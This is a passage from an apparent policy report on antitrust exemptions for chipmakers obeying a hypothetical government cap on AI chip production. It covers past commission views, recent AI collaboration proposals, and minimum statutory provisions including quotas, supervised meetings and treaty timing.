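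The commission rejected legal certainty as a reason for immunity, because every business has to manage the risk of lawsuits. Ocean carriers had argued that they would not share port equipment without immunity, even if a court might find the arrangement lawful. The commission replied that companies in other industries make investments just as large while obeying antitrust law. It also cited a survey showing that shipping rates had fallen most steeply as the carriers' price-setting groups lost power. Nor did it accept keeping prices stable for investors as a reason for immunity.

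The imaginary companies pass the first test for only some of their acts. Obeying a quota probably breaks no law, so immunity would mainly save them the cost of proving that. Meeting to plan factory closures is riskier, and the case for exempting it is stronger. On the second test, American buyers bear a cost of about $14.4 billion a year, mostly because of the cap rather than the exemption. The third test depends on whether limiting chips makes an AI catastrophe less likely, which Congress would have to decide before passing a cap.

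The commission was mostly considering industries that wanted to cooperate for their own benefit. Chipmakers under a cap would be following government orders, which gives them a stronger claim to certainty. That justifies firm protection for complying with the cap, but not for whatever else they do while it is in force.

If Congress granted an exemption, the commission wanted it to be limited and temporary. One option was to limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, as Congress has done for some research ventures and standards bodies. This would suit an honest mistake at a supervised meeting, for which a company might owe $10 billion instead of $30 billion, but it would be too generous for a secret price agreement.

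The commission also wanted every exemption to expire unless Congress renewed it after a report from the FTC. Congress rarely revisits exemptions, and by 2007 there were more than thirty. But if the protection expired before the cap did, the companies would have to keep obeying their quotas with less legal certainty. Congress could avoid this by keeping the immunity for obeying a quota in force as long as the quota and letting only the protection for meetings expire sooner.

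A vaguely worded shield would not give companies broad protection. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI) notes that the Supreme Court interprets even express statutory exemptions narrowly. The Antitrust Modernization Commission wanted regulatory statutes to state clearly how far they displace antitrust law.

### Proposals for AI

Recent proposals for AI mostly concern sharing information about dangerous models. U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, according to AIP, a physics organisation that tracks science legislation. The bill would establish how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Its stated purpose does not include limits on chip production.

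Others want the antitrust agencies to act. In a comment to the agencies, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. It pointed out that the agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors without replacing them. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, would extend these safe harbours to cover joint research and infrastructure for advanced computing. This extension would help companies build more of the computing capacity that a cap would restrict.

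*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025) considers output restrictions and surveys legislation and regulatory changes that could create safe harbours. But it deals with AI developers, whose reasons for pausing differ from a chipmaker's.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected experts' views on whether AI companies need special protection to jointly slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One feared that if agencies began weighing safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh many other social goals. Another thought explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance, and a third preferred direct regulation of AI.

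Guidance would be too weak for a cap required by law because it does not stop private buyers from suing. These experts were not considering such a cap. The expert who preferred regulation comes closest to the approach here, in which the government decides and the companies need little room to coordinate.

### Minimum provisions

For the three imaginary companies, a sufficient statute would contain at least these provisions:

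1. The regulator sets the total and each American quota, using data that each company submits separately.
2. A company is immune for staying within its quota and for any other act that a written order requires.
3. Companies may meet only to carry out an approved plan, with a federal employee present and a full record for the Justice Department and the FTC.
4. Antitrust law still applies to prices, customers, uncapped products and agreements to make fewer chips than the quotas allow.
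5. Federal law displaces state claims over protected acts, but no other state claims.
6. A foreign company is protected for its factories abroad only while its own government has a matching order in force.
7. Immunity for obeying a quota ends when the quota does, and protection for meetings ends after three years unless Congress renews it.

Companies should have to prove that what they did at a meeting fell within the approved plan, because they will have the best records of why they met and what they discussed. A company that only obeyed its quota should need to show just the order and its production figures.

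The oil-sharing statute does not require a federal employee to chair meetings of the International Energy Agency's bodies, but one must be present whenever companies meet to develop or carry out an agreement. A chip statute should keep this attendance requirement for meetings in Seoul or Tokyo, because Korean or Japanese officials may have no reason to stop a discussion that would harm only American buyers.

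The treaty should require each government to issue its order by the same date and to protect the same conduct under its own competition law. Suppose Japan issues its order six months late. If the Japanese company cuts output to its expected quota in the meantime, it acts voluntarily and has no American immunity. If it waits, it can legally keep producing at last year's rate, or about 750,000 chips in those six months, which is more than the American company may make in a year. The treaty could prevent this by delaying all three quotas until every order is in force.

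The European Union has no producer in this example, but its customers would pay more. The three governments would therefore need the European Commission's agreement before companies began meeting, even if the EU never joined the treaty.
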